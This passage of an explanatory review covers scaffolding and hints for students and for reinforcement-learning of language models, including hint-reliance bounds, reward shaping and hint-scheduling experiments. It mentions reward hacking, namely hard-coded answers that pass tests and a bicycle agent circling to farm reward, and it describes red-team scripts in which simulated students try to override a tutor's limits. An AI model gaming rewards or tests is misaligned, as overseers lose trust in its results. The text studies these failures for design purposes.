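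The trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students commonly make. GPT Base had to solve the problems itself and got only about half right, so some students using it may have copied wrong answers. The exam also came soon after practice, so the trial shows little about what students would remember weeks later.

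### Enforcing a limit on help

A chatbot told not to reveal answers may still do so when a frustrated student keeps asking. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university courses on data structures that sets a limit on help for every message. The limit is a position on this ladder.

| Rung | Most the tutor may reveal |
|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement, with nothing new about the problem |
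| H1 | A clearer statement of the problem |
| H2 | The relevant concept, slide or definition |
| H3 | A leading question about the next step |
| H4 | The approach in words, without code |
| H5 | A worked example of a different problem |
| H6 | An outline of the code with key lines left blank |
| H7 | The full solution |

An ordinary program, not a language model, sets the highest rung allowed. It uses the tutor's records of what the student has mastered and never reads what the student writes, so pleading or trickery in a student's messages can't raise the limit. The limit is higher for students who have mastered less, which agrees with the experiments in which beginners gained more from worked examples than advanced learners did. During an exam, the limit drops almost to zero. Only an instructor can allow full solutions.

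The language model then writes a reply under instructions that state the limit. A second program removes any solution code it finds. If the exchange looks risky, another language model compares the draft with the limit and can send it back for revision. This reviewing model doesn't receive the student's message either, so a student can't manipulate it directly.

Pisan tested this system on simulated students that followed scripts. Some asked honestly for help, while others demanded code, claimed that a teaching assistant had given permission, or tried to override the tutor's instructions. At first, the tutor stayed within its limit on only about 77 per cent of turns, and the judge called for changes to 43 per cent of its replies to honest requests. Pisan then changed the system based on the reason for each failure. In the final run, the tutor never exceeded its limit, and the judge called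 for no changes to its replies to honest requests.

Some of the failures show how hard it is to separate a hint from an answer. When the tutor was not allowed to give code, it would tell a student in words to replace "less than or equal" with "less than". This only identifies an error, and most ladders of help rank that fairly low, but when a program has a single wrong symbol, identifying it gives away the whole correction. Pisan changed the instructions so that at low rungs the tutor points to the general area and asks a question.

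A perfect score on this test is limited evidence that the system works. Each run had only about two dozen turns, so even with no failures the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in eight. Pisan had also repeatedly adjusted the system after failures on the same kinds of script, and real students may try things that aren't in the scripts. The program that removes code can miss a solution written in plain prose or in another programming language, which leaves the judge to catch it.

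The trial also measured only whether the tutor withheld answers, not whether students learned more as a result. Pisan argues for withholding partly on the grounds that revealing the answer is among the least effective kinds of feedback, but Kluger and DeNisi's review found that feedback had stronger effects when it included the correct solution. The difference may depend on whether the student has made a serious attempt first, which neither a blanket ban on answers nor free access to them takes into account.

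Strict limits may also drive students away. Pisan counts refusing too much as a failure, because a student who gives up on the tutor can paste the problem into an ordinary chatbot. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) found that students using a programming assistant that never showed solution code consistently wanted more direct help.

Pisan plans a trial to compare students who have no tutor, the limited tutor or a tutor that may explain everything. All three groups would take a test without help two weeks after finishing a unit. The two tutor groups would use the same system and course materials, which was not the case in Bastani and colleagues' comparison. A difference between the two would therefore be much easier to attribute to withholding the answer.

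## Mathematical models of help and learning

Trials can test only a few combinations of help, task and learner. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate the effect of help, so that they can choose an amount in other cases. Education researchers have proposed a formula for students, and reinforcement learning researchers have produced several results for programs that learn from scores.

### The assistance formula

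Koedinger, Pavlik, McLaren and Aleven proposed the assistance formula in 2008 as a way to find the best amount of help for students. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula across multiple dimensions of instructional assistance*, write it as

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

P is the probability that a student succeeds at a practice task. Sb is the benefit of a success, and Sc is the time it takes. Fb and Fc are the benefit and time for a failure; a failure can be useful if the student learns from the feedback that follows. The numerator is the average learning from one attempt and the denominator is the average time an attempt takes, so L is learning per unit of time.

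Help affects L partly by changing P. LearnLab's *Assistance* measures the amount of help by the probability that the student performs well during training, so more help means a higher P. It also suggests comparing two methods by how much information each gives. The two measures can give different results, since a long hint that no one understands adds information but doesn't raise P.

Suppose a success takes 10 seconds, a failure takes 40, and a failure is worth 2 points of learning. Suppose also that a success is worth less when the student had more help, because copying an answer from a bottom-out hint is poor practice.

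| Help | P | Value of a success | Learning per attempt | Seconds per attempt | Learning per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 10 | 4.4 | 31 | 8.5 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 8 | 6.2 | 19 | 19.6 |
| High | 0.95 | 3 | 2.95 | 11.5 | 15.4 |

A medium amount of help is best here only because the value of a success (third column) varies with the level of help. If a success were worth 8 points at every level of help, learning per minute would be 7.4, 19.6 and 40.2, and the student should have as much help as possible.

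Whatever the numbers, L is an average of the learning rates from successes (Sb/Sc) and failures (Fb/Fc), weighted by the time spent on each. If help changes only P, it just moves time between successes and failures, so the best policy is to give as much help as possible or none. A middle amount can be best only if help also changes a benefit or a cost. The formula therefore doesn't explain why moderate help might work. To use it, a researcher has to know how quickly successes lose their value as help increases.

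Pavlik and Koedinger had built a complete model of this kind only for the spacing of practice. They were working on two others, one for the balance between studying and testing and one for the balance between examples and problems. They hypothesized that the formula would also work for other kinds of help.

A longer gap before a student practises an item again leads to better long-term recall, but the student is more likely to fail to recall it, which takes up practice time. In *Using a Model to Compute the Optimal Schedule of Practice*, Pavlik and Anderson (2008) scheduled each item at the gap that gave the greatest long-term gain per unit of practice time. The best gap grew as the item became more stable in memory, much as a tutor gradually withdraws help as a student improves. In *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, Eglington and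 Pavlik (2020) found that students recalled up to 40 per cent more items when a similar model set the schedule.

This is good evidence that the approach works for memorizing separate items, where success is easy to define, but it doesn't provide the missing numbers for a hint about a proof or a comment on an essay.

The benefits also depend on when researchers measure them. Schmucker (2025) found that the help that most improved students' next try at the same question was not always the best for later questions. A designer who estimates Sb from performance during the lesson could choose a level of help that is too high for a test a week later.

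### The chance of a mixed group

The assistance formula assigns a separate value to each success and each failure. In group-relative reinforcement learning, the scores provide a signal only if the group contains both successes and failures.

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is whatever remains:

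1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the chance that a gate opens and lets an update through.

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance of a mixed group of 8 | Chance of a mixed group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 83% | More than 99% |
| 0.5 | 99% | More than 99% |
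| 0.8 | 83% | More than 99% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 28% |

With groups of eight, a hint that raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.5 makes mixed groups about thirteen times as common. A hint that raises the rate to 0.95 loses most of that gain. Unlike the assistance formula, this calculation shows the drawback of too much help without requiring an estimate of the value of a success.

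However, an overseer doesn't need to find the exact hint that makes the model succeed half the time, because any success rate between 0.2 and 0.8 gives a mixed group at least 83 per cent of the time. Being close to half matters somewhat more in versions of the algorithm that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues show that the size of the update in these versions also depends on the variance of the scores, which on average is proportional to p(1 − p). At a success rate of 0.2, p(1 − p) is 64 per cent of its maximum.

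An average success rate of 0.5 does not ensure that most groups are mixed, meaning that they contain both successes and failures. Suppose developers use a hint with a success rate of 0.05 for half of the groups and a hint with a success rate of 0.95 for the other half. The average is 0.5, but only 34 per cent of groups are mixed, compared with 99 per cent if a single hint gave 0.5 every time. Liao and colleagues use this argument against sampling many different hints for the same task. It also applies to a set of tasks in which half are trivial and half are impossible.

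Developers could also keep the prompt unchanged and sample more rollouts. At a success rate of 0.001, they would need about 693 rollouts for a 50% chance of at least one success. Liao and colleagues stress that the signal is missing because the sample is small. Some change to the weights would still make success more likely, but eight failures with equal scores don't show which change. With a hint, developers can find it using far less computation, provided that what the model learns with the hint carries over to the original prompt.

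The best hint changes as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues caution that this analysis covers the signal at a single training step, not the long-term course of learning.

The formula also leaves out what the model learns. A group with one success in eight and a group with one failure in eight both count as mixed, but training affects the model differently in each case. The lone success has an advantage of +2.65, so training strongly reinforces it, while the lone failure has an advantage of −2.65, so training mostly discourages a rare mistake. The formula also counts all successes equally, whether good or bad. If the tests accept hard-coded answers, a hint that leads half the rollouts to hard-code would get the formula's best possible value.

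### Hint reliance

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, try to measure whether a model's success with a hint is likely to help it without the hint. They train a second model to write hints for questions on which every rollout failed. They give this second model a failed attempt and a correct solution, and reward it more for hints that lead to both successful and failed rollouts and have low "hint reliance".

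In an example from Xia and colleagues, the model needs to simplify x² − 5x + 6. One hint is to factor the expression, which the model might have tried without the hint. Another gives the factored form, (x − 2)(x − 3), which does the critical step for the model. They expect solutions that follow the second hint to depend on it heavily, and therefore to transfer badly.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a rollout gives the probability of the whole rollout. To find a rollout's hint reliance, researchers take a correct solution that the model wrote with the hint, calculate its probability with and without the hint in the prompt, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio:

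reliance = log(probability with the hint / probability without the hint)

If a solution is equally probable with or without the hint, its reliance is zero. If it is twenty times as probable with the hint, its reliance is log 20, or about 3. The hint's reliance, ρ, is the average reliance of the correct rollouts that the model produces with the hint.

Xia and colleagues prove that

p ≥ pₕ × exp(−ρ)

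where p is the success rate without the hint and pₕ is the success rate with it. If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 1, it must succeed at least 18 per cent of the time without the hint. If ρ is 3, the guarantee drops to 2.5 per cent.

The proof writes the probability of a particular correct rollout as the overall success rate times that rollout's share of all successes. Doing this with and without the hint, then dividing and taking logarithms, splits ρ into two parts. The first, log(pₕ/p), measures how much the hint raises the success rate. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. This divergence is zero if the mix stays the same and is never negative, so ρ is at least log(pₕ/p). Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

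Suppose a question has only two correct solutions, one using algebra and one using geometry.

| Solution | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 8% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Geometry | 2% | 40% | 3.00 |
| Either | 10% | 50% | 2.44 on average |

Geometry accounts for four fifths of the successes with the hint, so it has the most weight in the average of 2.44. The higher success rate contributes log 5, or 1.61, to that average, and the shift in successes from algebra to geometry contributes the other 0.83. The true success rate without the hint is 10 per cent, and the bound guarantees at least 4.4 per cent.

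### What the bound does not guarantee

Xia and colleagues call this a transfer bound, but p and pₕ both describe the same model before it has learned anything from the hint. The bound therefore sets a minimum for how well the model currently does without the hint, and doesn't predict how well it will do after training.

The model could become completely dependent on the hint without violating the bound. Suppose it succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time without the hint and 50 per cent with it. After training, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the hint and still only 0.1 per cent without it. The minimum reliance rises from log 500 to log 900, or from about 6.2 to 6.8, and the bound holds both times. To prove that learning transfers, researchers would need to show how an update made with the hint in the prompt changes the model's answers when the hint is absent. That depends on how the network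 generalizes, which the bound does not account for.

By the same arithmetic, an overseer can't have both a strong signal and low reliance on a question the model almost never solves. Any hint that raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.5 must have a reliance of at least 6.2, whatever its wording. A hint with a reliance of 1 could raise the rate from 0.001 to at most 0.0027, and only about 2 per cent of groups of eight would then be mixed.

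Some questions that get a hint are easier, though. A model with a success rate of 0.1 still fails eight times in a row about 43 per cent of the time, and raising its success rate to 0.5 requires a reliance of only 1.6.

Hint reliance is more useful for choosing between hints to the same question. If two hints produce the same success rate, log(pₕ/p) is the same for both, so any difference in reliance comes from how much each hint changes the mix of correct solutions. The hint with lower reliance keeps the model closer to solutions it already finds sometimes, which are plausibly easier to reproduce without a hint.

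But a preference for familiar solutions can be a mistake. In the example above, the geometric method might be the better one to learn because it also works on harder questions. The hint's high reliance would count against it because the model seldom uses that method. If a model usually gets answers right by hard-coding or lucky guesses, a hint that encourages hard-coding or guessing may have low reliance.

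Reliance also depends on how the hint is introduced. Xia and colleagues found that a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" raised reliance because the model then began answers with "Given the hint". Such an opening is improbable without a hint in the prompt, even if the reasoning after it is ordinary.

In their experiments, Xia and colleagues also divide each rollout's reliance by its number of tokens so that long solutions don't automatically score worse. The bound no longer applies after this division, although the adjustment seems sensible. For example, if a 500-token solution has a reliance of 6.2, its reliance per token is about 0.012. Using that figure in the bound would give a minimum success rate of 49 per cent without the hint, when the true rate could be 0.1 per cent.

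The hint writer's reward is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by exp(−r/0.3), where r is this average reliance per token. For the 500-token solution, the exponential factor is 0.96, so the reward is only about 4% lower even though the model depends on the hint almost completely. The penalty is larger when reliance is high throughout a solution, as it might be if the hint gives a whole line of argument.

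Two hints for a geometry question, which asks for the path of the point where two moving lines cross, illustrate the trade-off. A hint writer trained with the reliance penalty wrote an 18-word hint suggesting that the model express the point in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. A hint writer trained without the penalty used 108 words to set up coordinates and tell the model which equations to write. The model succeeded on 13 per cent of rollouts with the short hint and 38 per cent with the long one. At these rates, about 66 per cent of rollout groups with the short hint and 98 per cent with the long one contain both successes and failures. The reward therefore favours the short hint only if its reliance factor is at least about one and a half times that of the long hint.

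The writer trained with the penalty can still give too much away. Another of its hints, for a question about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, mentions "a result just above 25", when the correct answer is exactly 25. Even with this hint, the model succeeded in only 13 per cent of rollouts. Xia and colleagues treat hints that leak the answer as invalid, but this example shows that neither their check nor the reliance penalty reliably prevents such leaks.

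Even without a guarantee, the penalty may be useful in practice. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, it slightly improved average test scores without hints.

### Rewards for progress

An overseer can also help by rewarding progress before the learner reaches the final answer, a method called reward shaping. This gives a learner that rarely succeeds more frequent feedback, but the learner may find a way to keep earning these rewards without finishing the task.

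In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap, it earned a reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

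In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 points for every forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. Going straight from the first position to the goal earns 106 points, but the learner can always earn more by going back and forth first, so finishing is never its best option.

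Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to give each state of the task a number called its potential, written Φ, and to reward changes in potential. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. When γ is 1, delay doesn't change a reward's value. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving forward adds 3 points as before, but moving back now subtracts 3. A trip forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, the same as without the extra reward.

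This works for any route because the intermediate potentials cancel. Moving from the first position to the third adds (3 − 0) + (6 − 3) = 6, which is the final potential minus the initial one. A detour adds and subtracts equal amounts. The potentials still cancel with discounting. If γ is 0.9, a move from a potential of 0 to one of 3 adds 2.7. The return move subtracts 3 one step later, which is equivalent to subtracting 2.7 at the start.

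Starting from state s, the extra rewards change the total value of every strategy by the same amount, −Φ(s). Without discounting, this requires the task to end eventually and the final state to have a potential of zero. The designer can make that potential zero by subtracting a constant from every potential. The best strategy therefore stays best, and a nearly best strategy stays nearly best. Researchers call this result potential-based reward shaping.

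The condition is stricter than some tasks require. In Klassen's example, a bonus of 1 point for moving forward, with no penalty for moving back, would be harmless, since the rider would still lose a point on a round trip. The rider gains from going back and forth only if the bonus exceeds 2. But a designer has to know the task well to choose a safe bonus this way, whereas potential-based rewards are safe however many points each move loses and whichever routes are available.

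An overseer can use the method to reward milestones. In another of Klassen's examples, an agent has to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag. The state records which flags have been collected, so the agent can't earn the same credit twice. If an overseer instead rewards a model for every correct-looking line of a proof, the model might earn more reward by writing extra lines.

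A good potential can also make learning much easier. The ideal potential for each state is the total reward that the best strategy would earn from there. The best move in any state then has an expected immediate reward of zero and every worse move has a negative one, so the learner doesn't have to look ahead. To calculate these potentials exactly, the overseer would have to know the value of the best solution from every state, so in practice designers use estimates. For an agent crossing a grid in which each move works 80 per cent of the time, Ng and his colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A successful step towards the goal then earns 1.25 extra points, which on average roughly offsets the 1-point penalty for each attempt.

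The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best strategy, and a poor potential can mislead it for a long time. Shaping also preserves whatever strategy the original reward favours. If the tests accept hard-coded answers and hard-coding is the easiest way to pass, it remains the best strategy after shaping.

In group-relative training, all the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so without discounting, potential-based rewards add the same total to each of them. An algorithm that compares only total scores removes this amount when it subtracts the group's average, so a group of eight failures still produces no signal. The extra rewards can help only if the algorithm credits each step separately.

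## Training experiments with hints for language models

To find out whether hints leave a lasting improvement, researchers typically train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with ordinary group-relative reinforcement learning and the other with hints in some of its prompts. They then give both copies the same tests, with only the questions in the prompts. Most of the problems come from competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

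### How much of the solution to reveal

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, compared four kinds of hint using a method called NuRL. When all of a model's rollouts on a problem failed, they added a hint to the question and the model tried again. The model had written the hints itself before training. The researchers gave it each question with the correct answer and asked it to explain why the answer was right, then turn the explanation into a hint. An overseer who has the right answers could therefore use this method without being better at the subject than the model.

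In one example problem, the players on three teams receive balls of various colours, and the model has to work out what percentage of all the balls are yellow.

| Kind of hint | What it contained for this problem |
|---|---|
| Abstract cue | The method: count the yellow balls, divide by the total for all teams and multiply by 100 |
| Partial steps | The start of a solution, up to the number of yellow balls, 72 × 4 = 288 |
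| Explanation | A complete solution, ending with 14.35% |
| Answer | A statement that the answer is 14.35%, with a request not to accept it blindly |

The more directly a hint revealed the answer, the worse the model did later without hints. Abstract cues gave the best results, followed closely by partial steps and then by explanations. Giving the answer did serious harm because the model's score depended only on its final answer, so it learned to repeat the one in the prompt and had nothing to repeat at test time. Students take the same shortcut when they click through to a bottom-out hint and copy the answer.

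The conditions differed in more than the amount of help. In the explanation condition, Chen and colleagues replaced failed rollouts with written explanations instead of adding a hint to the question, so the model was partly imitating text it had not produced as an attempt. The abstract cue in the example also may not reveal less than the partial steps. The cue lays out the whole method and leaves only the arithmetic, while the partial steps give one intermediate result and leave the model to plan the rest.

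Liao and colleagues found no such decline when they varied the detail of hints but always withheld the answer. Their method, SAGE, uses three levels of hint. For example, one problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The first level suggests rewriting both numerals as expressions in b. The second adds that if b + 7 divides 9b + 7, it also divides any combination of the two that eliminates b. The third gives the subtraction, 9b + 7 − 9(b + 7), and the instruction to list the divisors of the constant that remains, which leaves the model little to do but arithmetic.

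They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 4,500 problems chosen because earlier training had never produced a correct solution to them. The table shows its average score on six mathematics tests, without hints, after 200 training steps.

| Source of the hints | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, writing new hints throughout training | 56.7 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| The model itself, writing once before training | 55.6 | 54.9 | 57.0 |
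| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |

Training without hints gave 54.1, barely above the model's 53.3 before training. Every kind of hint helped, and the most detailed ones did at least as well as the vaguest. The two studies are compatible if most of the harm in NuRL came from revealing the answer. Chen and colleagues note that their explanations often revealed the answer too. On this reading, an overseer can safely give a lot of detail about the method, provided the model still has to reach the result.

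Abstract cues produced modest gains. NuRL raised three small models' average scores on six tests by 1.6, 1.8 and 0.8 points over training without hints. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hints instead, the gains were 3.4, 3.0 and 1.4 points. Extra practice doesn't explain the gains, because the models trained without hints made 16 attempts at every problem, while those trained with NuRL made eight, and eight more only if the first eight all failed.

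Chen and colleagues also argue that hints let a model solve problems it could not solve before. They gave a model 1,024 attempts at each test question and measured the share of questions it solved at least once. On a test of reasoning about dates, this share was 86 per cent after ordinary training and 94 per cent after NuRL. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it rose from 64 to 70 per cent. But GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would almost certainly choose the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. The GPQA result may only mean that the model's answers had become more varied.

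### Hints that the model could do without

Xia and colleagues trained models with and without penalizing the hint writer for high hint reliance. They tested two models on six mathematics benchmarks and two non-mathematical ones.

| Training | Mathematics, 7B model | Other subjects, 7B model | Mathematics, 3B model | Other subjects, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 41.1 | 47.4 | 21.9 | 33.1 |
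| Hints without the penalty | 42.7 | 49.2 | 23.7 | 34.5 |
| Hints with the penalty | 44.2 | 51.0 | 24.6 | 35.3 |

Here 7B and 3B mean 7 and 3 billion weights. The penalty added between 0.8 and 1.8 points in all four columns. Without it, reliance climbed steadily during training, as one would expect if the hint writer was learning to do more of the work. The penalty kept reliance low and made the hints shorter and less mathematical.

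For the trapezoid problem that asks for the shorter diagonal, the writer trained without the penalty told the model to draw a line parallel to one side, which creates a triangle with sides of 10, 12 and 14. It then told the model to find an angle of this triangle with the law of cosines and use that angle in the original figure. The model succeeded on half of its rollouts with this 97-word hint, compared with 13 per cent with the vaguer hint from the writer trained with the penalty. However, the writer that gave hints like the longer one produced a weaker model.

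The comparison between the last two rows is the most reliable part of this experiment, because Xia and colleagues ran both versions themselves with the same kind of hint writer. Comparisons with other methods are less reliable. Liao and colleagues' model, which wrote its own hints, reached 42.3 on mathematics in the 7B column, but Xia and colleagues used a separate hint writer that started out far better at mathematics than the model it was helping. In Liao and colleagues' tests, an untrained model of the writer's type scored 65.8 and the untrained 7B model scored 37.8. The stronger hint writer may explain some of the difference between 42.3 and 44.2.

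### The smallest useful hint

*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used the opening of a stronger model's solution as the hint and let the model write the rest. The more often the model failed without help, the more of the solution it saw, up to a set limit. With a limit of 20 per cent, a model that failed every unaided attempt saw about a fifth of the solution, one that failed half of them saw about a tenth, and one that always succeeded saw almost nothing. For models that answer questions about images, scores were highest with a 20 per cent limit and fell when it was raised or lowered. At this setting, the average reward on hinted attempts stayed between 0.5 and 0.7, close to the success rate that most often gives a group containing both successes and failures.

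The 20 per cent figure isn't a general rule. Zhang, Tan and colleagues used a 40 per cent limit for text-only mathematics. Their solutions for the image questions averaged 3,100 tokens, so 20 per cent of an average solution was about 620 tokens, nearly three times the length of an entire solution in some earlier datasets. The information is also spread unevenly, since the opening of a proof may contain its main idea or only definitions.

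A 7B model trained this way averaged 58.6 per cent on six tests, compared with 56.5 after training without hints. Models trained with two earlier methods, which gave larger hints on the hardest problems, averaged only 51.8 and 43.7, although such methods could push the average reward during training above 0.9. This gap suggests that the models had come to depend heavily on the hints. But Zhang, Tan and colleagues re-implemented the earlier methods for much longer solutions than the originals used, and some of those training runs crashed, so the earlier methods might do better under the conditions they were designed for.

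They also found a problem with scoring hinted and unhinted attempts together in group-relative training. Suppose a model makes four attempts without a hint and one succeeds, then four with a hint and three succeed. Half of the eight attempts are correct, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Three of the four attempts that training reinforces began with text the model didn't write, and three of the four it discourages were written entirely by the model. When the researchers scored attempts this way, success with hints kept rising while success without them collapsed.

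Their remedy gives more weight to successes that were harder to achieve. In this example, it doubles the advantage of the unaided success to +2 and cuts that of each hinted success to about +0.67. It also penalises failures more when the model had help, giving −1.5 for the hinted failure and −0.5 for each unaided one. However, removing this adjustment from the full method lowered the average test score only from 58.6 to 57.7. A real collapse should have lowered the score far more, unless the researchers tested a version of the model from before it happened.

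Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowRL*, looked for the fewest facts a model needs. They had DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, solve each problem and list the mathematical principles the solution required, about six per problem, then checked that no principle gave away the answer. Before any training, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 60.5 per cent across eight tests when given no principles, 61.0 when given all of them and 63.9 when given a selected two or three.

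Yu and colleagues removed each principle in turn to see whether the score rose. These results alone could not show which subset to keep, because two principles can overlap, so that the model needs either one but not both, or one can make the other clearer. In about half of the cases they examined, removing together several principles whose individual removal had raised the score worked less well than the individual results had suggested. They therefore discarded only the clearest cases and tested combinations of the rest.

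Each subset was picked because the model scored well with it on that same problem, so part of the gain may be luck. But a random selection of two or three principles did as well as the full list (61.2), which suggests that most of the list was unnecessary. After training with selected principles on the harder problems, the model averaged 70.1 per cent without hints, 9.6 points above its starting score. That gain includes whatever the same training would have achieved without hints. The model still did better with principles in the prompt (74.2), so it had not fully learned to do without them.

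### When to give a hint

Chen and colleagues compared introducing hints from the start of training with introducing them only after ordinary training had stopped improving the model. They also compared giving hints on every problem with giving them only when every unaided rollout had failed. The table shows scores on MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Problems with hints | Hints from the start | Hints after ordinary training levelled off |
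|---|---|---|
| All problems | 53.4 | 53.1 |
| Only those on which every rollout failed | 56.1 | 58.0 |

Training without hints scored 56.9, so only one of the four policies beat it. The pattern was the same on GPQA, although the best policy was only 0.3 points ahead of training without hints. Withholding hints until the model had failed made more difference than waiting for ordinary training to level off.

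Hints on problems the model can already solve may remove the training signal by making every rollout succeed. They also replace practice on questions without hints, the only kind on the test. The pattern resembles the expertise reversal effect in students, though the cause is different.

Several methods try to match hints to the model's progress.

| Method | When the model gets a hint | How the amount changes |
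|---|---|---|
| NuRL | After every unaided rollout fails | It stays the same |
| SAGE | After every unaided rollout fails | It rises through three levels until a rollout succeeds |
| SAGE-Light, a cheaper version | After fewer than 35% of rollouts succeed in one pass through the problems | It rises by one level on the next pass |
| QuestA | Throughout training | The first 50% of a solution for 100 steps, then the first 25% |
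| ADHint | On each problem the model often fails | It follows the model's failure rate on that problem |

QuestA reduces help at a fixed time, like the fading schedule in the experiments on worked examples. The other methods respond to the model's results. SAGE gives a hint for a problem only while the model can't solve it alone, so it withdraws hints without a schedule. Liao and colleagues found that their models used fewer hints as training went on.

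The evidence slightly favours adjusting hints in response to the model's results. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues replaced their rule with one that reduced hints over time, the average score dropped by one to two points, depending on how they tested the model. Liao and colleagues found that SAGE's rising hint levels led to a score 0.9 points higher than hints fixed at the second level.

Writing new hints during training mattered more than the choice of hint level. In a longer run of 400 steps with second-level hints, the model scored 55.4 when it had written one hint per problem before training and 58.3 when it kept writing new ones. Variety explained only part of the gain, since writing ten different hints per problem in advance gave 56.3. Liao and colleagues suggest that a model's recent hints suit its current abilities better.

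### A teacher that writes and withdraws scaffolds

AutoScaffold goes further by letting a stronger model decide what help to give. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the teacher. In their most detailed experiment, this teacher helped a model with 1.5 billion weights learn ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating food or examining an object under a lamp.

Every ten training steps, the teacher reviewed the model's recent attempts. It could look up success rates for each type of task, read individual attempts, compare successes with failures on the same task and check its own earlier decisions. It then wrote general advice for each type of task and chose how often to include it in the prompts, up to half of the time so that the model also practised without it.

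At step 40, for example, the model often failed to find the second object in tasks that required moving two, so the teacher added a strategy for finding it. In heating tasks, the model kept picking the object up again after putting it in the right place, and the teacher rewrote its advice to tell the model to place the object once and stop. The model was already doing well at cleaning tasks, so the teacher left that advice unchanged but showed it less often.

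The system tested new advice on held-out tasks before using it. The teacher saw how often the model succeeded with no advice, with the current advice and with the proposed advice. It could then accept the new advice, keep the old, combine them or remove both. The teacher was instructed to start withdrawing advice once the model succeeded without it more than half the time.

In one complete run, the teacher began with step-by-step procedures, removed most of them between steps 50 and 80, and later added short reminders about the remaining failures. The teacher increased its help again for the two-object tasks, which were still difficult for the model.

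All the success rates below come from tests without advice.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| AutoScaffold | 93.9% |
| No scaffolds | 86.7% |
| Scaffolds in every prompt | 86.0% |
| Teacher sees a fixed sample of failures and has no memory | 85.3% |
| Teacher's edits used without validation | 79.8% |
| Scaffolds that never change | 78.6% |

Perhaps the most useful result for an overseer is that unvalidated advice from the teacher left the model worse off than no advice, even though the teacher was far more capable than the model and had read its failures in detail. Advice based on a few failures may not suit other tasks of the same type, and here it stayed in use for at least ten training steps.

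The last row is weaker evidence against fixed help than it appears. For the fixed help, Zhang and colleagues used strategies that other researchers had published for a different model, instead of freezing the teacher's own advice. The low score may therefore reflect poor advice as much as a failure to update it.

Zhang and colleagues tested updating the advice more fairly in a second experiment. At several points between steps 20 and 80, they made three copies of the model and trained each for 20 more steps, one with the newly revised advice, one with the previous advice and one with none. The copy with the revised advice did best every time. Because the copies started identical, this is good evidence that the revisions helped at those points, at least over the next 20 steps.

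The advantage was smaller in mathematics. Using the same 4B model as Liao and colleagues, AutoScaffold averaged 70.1 per cent on six tests, compared with 70.0 for SAGE, which used a simple rule and no stronger teacher, and 68.7 for training without hints. On another model, AutoScaffold scored 62.4, compared with 61.1 for QuestA and 60.4 for training without hints, and took about a third as many steps as QuestA. AutoScaffold started from QuestA's partial solutions, so it needed fewer steps because it adjusted the hints and added general advice. The teacher increased the average share of each solution it showed from 29 to 34 per cent over the first 100 steps, then reduced it to 27 per cent.

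### Gains of a few points

Most of these improvements are between one and four points, and small differences in testing can change scores by more than that. Chen and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both tested the same Llama model with 3 billion weights on MATH 500 before training it further. It scored 35.7 in the first study and 44.7 in the second. The nine-point gap must come from details of the testing, such as the wording of the prompt and the way the model sampled its answers.

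This makes baselines copied from other papers risky. Xia and colleagues took their figure of 41.1 for training without hints from Liao and colleagues, but using the same problems and building on the same code reduced the risk. Zhang and colleagues also took many of their baselines from earlier work. Their overall score of 93.9 on ALFWorld is the simple average across six types of task, but the baseline score of 86.7 is not. The simple average for that baseline is about 84.6, so the comparison understates the gain.

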